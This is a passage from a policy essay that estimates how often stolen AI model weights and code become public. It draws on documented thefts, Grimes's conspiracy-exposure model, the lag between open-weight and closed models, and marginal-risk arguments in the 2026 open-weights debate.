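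In nine of the 32 documented thefts, outsiders knew about the theft for at least a year while none of the material was public. The thieves were state hackers (Google in 2009, Microsoft in 2020, FireEye and F5), Linwei Ding, Peter Williams, and Lapsus$ (T-Mobile, SASCAR and Rockstar). Only Rockstar's *Grand Theft Auto V* code has become public since. Including *The Witcher 3*, which is known from the volunteers' list of games, would make it two in ten. So material that is still private a year after outsiders learn of its theft usually seems to stay private for longer, though four of these nine thefts were by states, and Lapsus$ no longer had a copy of the T-Mobile material.

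### Counting a spree as one theft or ten

The rate also depends on how thefts by the same group are counted. If one group committed ten of the thefts in the example with 40 public releases and 20 known private thefts, those ten could count as ten cases or one.

| Way of counting | Naive rate | Corrected rate (d = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim separately | 67% | 29% |
| Ten publications by one group counted as one | 61% | 24% |
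| Ten private thefts by one group counted as one | 78% | 42% |

A private spree makes more difference than a public one after the correction, because the formula multiplies every known private theft by five.

Lapsus$ committed seven of the 32 documented thefts, and five of those became public. Counting the seven as one case that is five-sevenths public lowers the naive rate only from 67 percent to 65. The hackers who attacked Google in 2009 also targeted other companies. If twenty of those companies also lost code, and a researcher counted each as a private theft, the naive rate would fall much further, to 20 in 50, or 40 percent.

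Counting victims makes sense for a company that wants to know what would happen after a theft from its own network. But ten decisions by one group provide less information than one decision by each of ten groups. Statisticians can allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of thefts in the spree and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Ten thefts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent cases.

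### Estimating secrecy from exposed secrets

A similar problem was central to a debate about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how quickly large conspiracies fail. If each of N conspirators has a probability p of giving the secret away in a year, the expected number of exposures a year in his model is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance that the conspiracy fails within t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

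Grimes estimated p from three scandals: PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each was at least 50 percent likely to have been exposed by the time it was. PRISM involved at most 30,000 people and was exposed after six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. He used this, his lowest estimate, to calculate that a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would probably have come out within 3.7 years.

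All three conspiracies were in Grimes's data because somebody had exposed them. Suppose that nine other programmes as large as PRISM stayed secret for the same six years. Then only one in ten was exposed in that time, and p is about a seventh of Grimes's figure. His moon-landing conspiracy would last about 14 years instead of 3.7, but it would still have failed long ago because it supposedly involved so many people. A stolen model might have only a handful of holders, so an error of that size in p could change whether a leak is likely within a few years.

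Grimes acknowledged that using exposed conspiracies might make p too high. He thought his other assumptions more than offset this, because he had deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret. A reader's comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out an error in the equations for groups whose size changes. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations and kept the conclusions, but did not revisit unexposed conspiracies.

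*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) focuses on that question. Hagen argues that the three exposed conspiracies may be a biased sample, because nobody knows how many others have never come out, and that the three have little in common. He cites the philosopher David Coady's remark that no one can give an example of a secret that is still safe, however many there are. Another philosopher, M Dentith, objected that no conspirator exposed any of the three scandals, although Grimes's model is about conspirators who talk. Hagen thinks this objection goes slightly too far, because the people who revealed the scandals at least worked inside the institutions.

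Hagen also objects to the headcounts. Most NASA employees would not have needed to know that a landing was fake, and he suggests that only a few hundred people might have been able to reveal it. Someone estimating the rate for AI models could make a similar mistake by counting all of a company's employees, since only some of them can copy the weights.

Coady also points out that exposure doesn't mean a conspiracy failed, because many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their aim. Similarly, if a stolen model were published two years after the theft, that would count towards P, but a thief who wanted a temporary lead over competitors would already have had that lead.

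### Bounds on the publication rate

The stolen material was published in 63 to 69 percent of the 32 documented thefts, depending on what happened to the code from Mistral and GitHub. This is probably close to an upper limit for thefts in general, as long as outsiders are more likely to hear of a public leak than of a private theft. Unlisted leaks or late publications could raise the rate, but only if they outnumbered the uncounted private thefts by about two to one.

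The record sets no useful lower limit because nothing in it rules out a very low detection rate. The table below shows the corrected rate for 20 public releases and ten known private thefts. The last column gives the rate of publication within six months of the theft, assuming that 60 percent of publications happen that soon, as in the ten cases where the delay is reasonably clear.

| Detection rate | Ever public | Public within six months |
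|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 29% | 17% |
| 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 1% |

The figures in the last column are probably a little high because quick leaks are easier to date than slow ones. When a leak is quick, the owner often still has a record of the break-in. The ten cases exclude the Windows XP code, for example, because the date of the theft is unknown.

The estimate depends as much on the mix of thieves as on the detection rate. None of the six documented thefts by states ended with the state publishing what it stole. If states published material from 39 percent of their thefts, the chance of seeing no such publication in six thefts would be only 5 percent, so 39 percent is a reasonable upper limit for them. Microsoft and FireEye lost their files in the same operation, and counting that as one case raises the limit to 45 percent. If Schneier was right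 that Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers, states published material from one of seven thefts, and the limit is about 52 percent. Including the uncounted private thefts would lower all three limits, probably by a lot, because outsiders are least likely to notice thefts by spies.

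## Whether the record supports the leak-anyway argument

People who say that a closed model will leak anyway may mean that everyone will eventually get its weights, so secrecy only delays what open release would do at once. Or they may mean only that a capable rival, such as a foreign state, will steal the weights, whether or not the public ever sees them. How often thieves publish what they steal matters a great deal to the first claim but hardly at all to the second.

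Howard's essay contains both versions of the argument. He calls the proliferation of models impossible to control, which suggests that everyone will have them. But he also fears a society in which only people rich enough to train a leading model, or with "the moral disregard to steal" one, have access. These predictions conflict, because anyone who could download leaked weights would have access too.

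Howard could answer that honest people and companies would avoid a stolen copy, much as Stanford's researchers held back Alpaca while they talked to Meta. A leak would then help people who ignore the law and leave everyone else with the restricted service. In that respect a leak would be worse than an open release of the same model, but this matters only if a leak is likely.

### The chance that closed weights become public

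If thieves have a 50 percent chance of getting a closed model's weights and 20 percent of thieves publish what they steal, theft has a 10 percent chance of making the weights public, compared with 100 percent if the developer releases them.

The 20 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many private thefts are missing from the record. But the comparison doesn't depend on the exact rate, because even if every thief published, theft would make these weights public only half the time. The broad version of the argument holds only if theft and publication are both nearly certain, and at most 69 percent of the 32 documented thefts ended in publication.

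Now suppose that the only likely thief is a rival state's intelligence service, again with a 50 percent chance of success:

| Developer's choice | Publication rate | Chance that the state has the weights | Chance that everyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep closed | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Keep closed | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Keep closed | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Release openly | Not relevant | 100% | 100% |

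The publication rate affects the public's chance of having the weights, but it would affect the state's chance only if somebody else stole the weights and published them. If there were an independent 5 percent chance of that, the state's chance would rise from 50 percent to 52.5 percent.

The narrow version of the argument therefore depends on how well developers protect their weights and how hard states try to get them. The record shows no confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

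Someone who accepts the narrow version still needs another reason to favour release. If a state is certain to get the weights, open release gives that state nothing new but makes them available to everyone else. Zuckerberg's reason in 2024 was that closing models would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. Jacob Coxon also thinks Chinese spies can take the weights, but he wants stricter security instead.

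### What a four-month lag changes

A leak matters less if people can soon download something just as good. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

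The lag seems to be longer for hacking, one of the abilities that worry governments most. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026. The model performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 in longer exercises. CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Barry reached a similar result for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figure, putting the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

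| Estimate by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Four months is a reasonable general figure for the lag, somewhat shorter than the six months Scott Alexander estimated. This short lag supports the case for release, because withholding a model delays public access to similar abilities by only about four months, even if nobody steals it. But the delay ends because other developers choose to publish their models, not because of theft. If they stopped, the lag would grow and the argument would weaken.

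A short lag before open-weight models catch up also weakens the case that leaks make secrecy pointless, because a slow leak loses most of its value. Suppose a model has the same 50 percent chance of being stolen, on the day it goes on sale, and the same 20 percent chance of being published if stolen. If 60 percent of publications come within six weeks and the rest take about a year or longer, as in the documented cases with a reasonably clear delay, the chance of a quick leak is 6 percent. A leak after one month would give the public the model three months before open-weight models caught up. Averaged over all outcomes, that is about five days of early access, compared with about 120 days under open release.

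With a lag of only four months, a developer that withholds a model prevents four months of possible misuse and denies honest users four months of benefits, so the decision matters less either way than it would with a longer lag. Theft before a model goes on sale could matter more. If a company used a model internally for six months before selling it, a leak at the start of that period could put the public ten months ahead.

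The lag may also change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open-weight models, could fall up to nine months behind. It attributed this to reduced access to rented processors and to American companies' defences against distillation. If the lag grew to nine months, withholding a model would delay public access for longer. But the same documented leaks would count as quick, because none took between six weeks and nine months.

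People with only a gaming computer wait longer than four months for a model they can run that matches the leading ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such machines matched the leading models within a year. A leak of a very large model wouldn't shorten that wait much, since these people couldn't run it at home.

### Whether one leak is enough

Supporters of the argument can reply that a 10 percent chance of a leak understates the problem, because a single leak is enough and nobody can undo it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers can work with websites to stop further downloads of published weights but cannot revoke the copies people already have.

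The developer doesn't have to keep the weights secret forever, though, only until open-weight models catch up. Irreversibility is also a reason to wait, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. If the chance of a leak is 10 percent, a developer that waits has a 90 percent chance of still being able to choose whether to publish.

The chance of at least one leak grows with the number of models. If a company brings out ten leading models over several years and each has an independent 10 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 65 percent. But on average only one of the ten would leak, while open release would make all ten public.

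Several thieves might also steal the same model. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of publishing it, 14 successful thefts would make publication 96 percent likely. If the thieves are all intelligence services with a 2 percent chance each, 14 thefts would make publication only 25 percent likely. So even if every major government had a copy, the model could still have a good chance of staying private.

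### The forecast of frequent leaks

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that "we should expect model weight leaks to be frequent" because the files were relatively small, usually under 256 gigabytes, and people could share them without leaving a trace. Their example was LLaMA, which had leaked within about a week of its release.

The prediction was reasonable at the time. Three sets of weights leaked between October 2022 and July 2023: NovelAI's models, LLaMA and SDXL 0.9. At that pace, about a dozen more would have leaked by December 2026. The only confirmed leak of notable weights in the record since July 2023 is Miqu, in January 2024, although Llama 3.1 allegedly appeared a day early in July 2024.

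The forecast of "frequent" leaks looks wrong so far for public leaks of important models, though "frequent" is too vague to test precisely. If it meant once a year on average, there would still be about a 15 percent chance of seeing no more than one leak in this period. Some leaks of obscure models may also be missing from the record. The forecast may have been right about private thefts, which outsiders can't count.

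Changes in how developers release models probably explain part of the decline. LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 leaked when their developers were sending weights to selected outsiders, and Miqu leaked in a similar way. Developers now more often publish the weights themselves or serve the model through an interface, so fewer models have a large group of people holding a secret copy. Larger files may also have reduced leaks, since the largest version of Llama 3.1 is more than three times Seger and colleagues' limit.

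Despite the likelihood of leaks, Seger and colleagues recommended that developers withhold some highly capable models, at least initially, and look for safer ways to provide the benefits of openness. One option is a staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access and watches for problems. Another is to give selected researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers have. Providing this access through an interface is safer than sending out the weights, which would recreate the conditions in which LLaMA leaked.

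### Leaks of weights the developer had shared

In three of the four confirmed leaks of weights, the developer had already given copies to outsiders. Only the NovelAI models became public after a break-in, and their developer, Anlatan, was a small company that had just launched its product. The four cases are therefore weak evidence about a company that keeps its best model on its own computers and has far more to spend on security.

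The older thefts of source code have a similar limitation. The Windows code in 2004 probably came from a company Microsoft had shared it with, and Apple's iBoot code came from an employee whose friends wanted it. A developer can reduce both risks by letting fewer people copy the weights. That would make a public leak less likely without making theft by a state much less likely, so the broad version of the argument could become weaker while the narrow one stayed just as plausible.

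### People without access after a private theft

If a thief keeps a stolen model private, most potential misusers still can't use it. For example, a fraudster can't run a model that a foreign intelligence service in another country has copied and kept. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes potential misusers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Somebody who lacks most of these is unlikely to steal a model from an AI company but might be able to download one that has been leaked.

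NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, similarly warned that widely available weights could let "a wider range of actors" use a model's abilities and strip out its safeguards.

The cost of running a large model would stop fewer of these people than it might seem. Seger and colleagues point out that some kinds of misuse need only a few answers, such as when an attacker has to find just one serious flaw. They estimated that renting the processors to run the largest Llama 2 model cost about $4 an hour. At similar prices, running the largest Llama 3.1 model for a day would cost about $530. A criminal could afford this far more easily than the cost of stealing a model from a leading AI company.

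Criminals can get access to closed models by opening accounts under false names, and safeguards sometimes fail. But the company can close the accounts it catches.

### Marginal risk

The leak-anyway argument relies on a comparison with what would happen without open release. Kapoor and colleagues make this comparison using marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds to that already posed by closed models, web search and other technology. For example, a model that only repeats what a criminal could read in an encyclopedia adds little.

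Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. The assessor names a particular threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states any assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list, they found the analysis incomplete in six.

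Publishing a model can be compared with a closed release as well as with no release. If a closed version has a probability p of leaking and causing the same harm as publication, then publishing adds a share 1 − p of that harm on average. With a 10 percent chance of a leak, the decision to publish accounts for 90 percent of the harm. Publishing would add almost no harm only if p were close to 100 percent.

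The first of the six steps requires doing this calculation separately for each kind of misuser. Open release adds half of the possible harm from a state with a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights, and 90 percent of the possible harm from a lone criminal who can get them only from a public leak. Seger and colleagues discuss this issue as "counterfactual possession", or how likely an attacker or defender would be to get the material without publication.

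Existing open-weight models also reduce the additional risk from a leak. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that one such model, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack. A leaked model with the same ability would add little to that danger, but one that found unknown flaws much more cheaply would add more.

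Such judgements go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk when used to automate searches for software flaws, but considerable risk when used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. AISI has since found that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability it had measured. The 2024 assessment of hacking is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if such a model became public.

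The baseline can also be hard to agree on. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off worldwide because it couldn't practically separate users by nationality. According to The Next Web, Anthropic objected that the ability that prompted the restriction was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. This is a marginal-risk argument, but GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so the ability was available through a service that OpenAI could monitor, not as weights that anyone could alter.

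A low marginal risk also doesn't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework provides no way to weigh the risk against the benefits. A developer might reasonably publish a model even if 90 percent of the harm would not have happened without publication, as long as the total harm was small and many people would benefit.

### The positions of July 2026

The most prominent recent argument for open weights is about those benefits. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release triggered an industry campaign in defence of open weights, including a letter dated 24 July that urged Washington not to restrict them. The Trump administration had weighed action against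 open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which keep their own leading models closed.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use AI without paying for the most expensive models. They also expect more competition, and they want customers to be able to keep their data and improvements instead of depending on one supplier. On security, they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss.

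They mention once that closed models "can be breached", as one of several reasons not to assume that closed systems are safe. They do not claim that the weights will leak anyway and that secrecy is therefore pointless. Their case would be much the same if no closed model had ever leaked, so a low publication rate doesn't refute it. Part of their case doesn't depend on the newest models, because they expect organisations to use cheaper, specialised ones for most everyday work.

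Anthropic did not sign. In a company statement published a few days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also wrote that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". The signatories also acknowledge that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

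Both sides have commercial interests. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that strict rules on open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei says this has never been his goal. Many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services people use to run open models.

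Amodei worries most that an authoritarian state will have a more powerful model than the United States. He considers it irrelevant whether that model's weights are public, and thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a state trained in secret. This also limits the narrow version of the argument, because a state that can train its own leading model doesn't need to steal one. He would rather restrict sales of advanced chips to China and act against large-scale distillation.

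He disagrees with the signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, a four-month delay in public access would give defenders little time. He wants governments to require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, including those the developer plans to keep closed.
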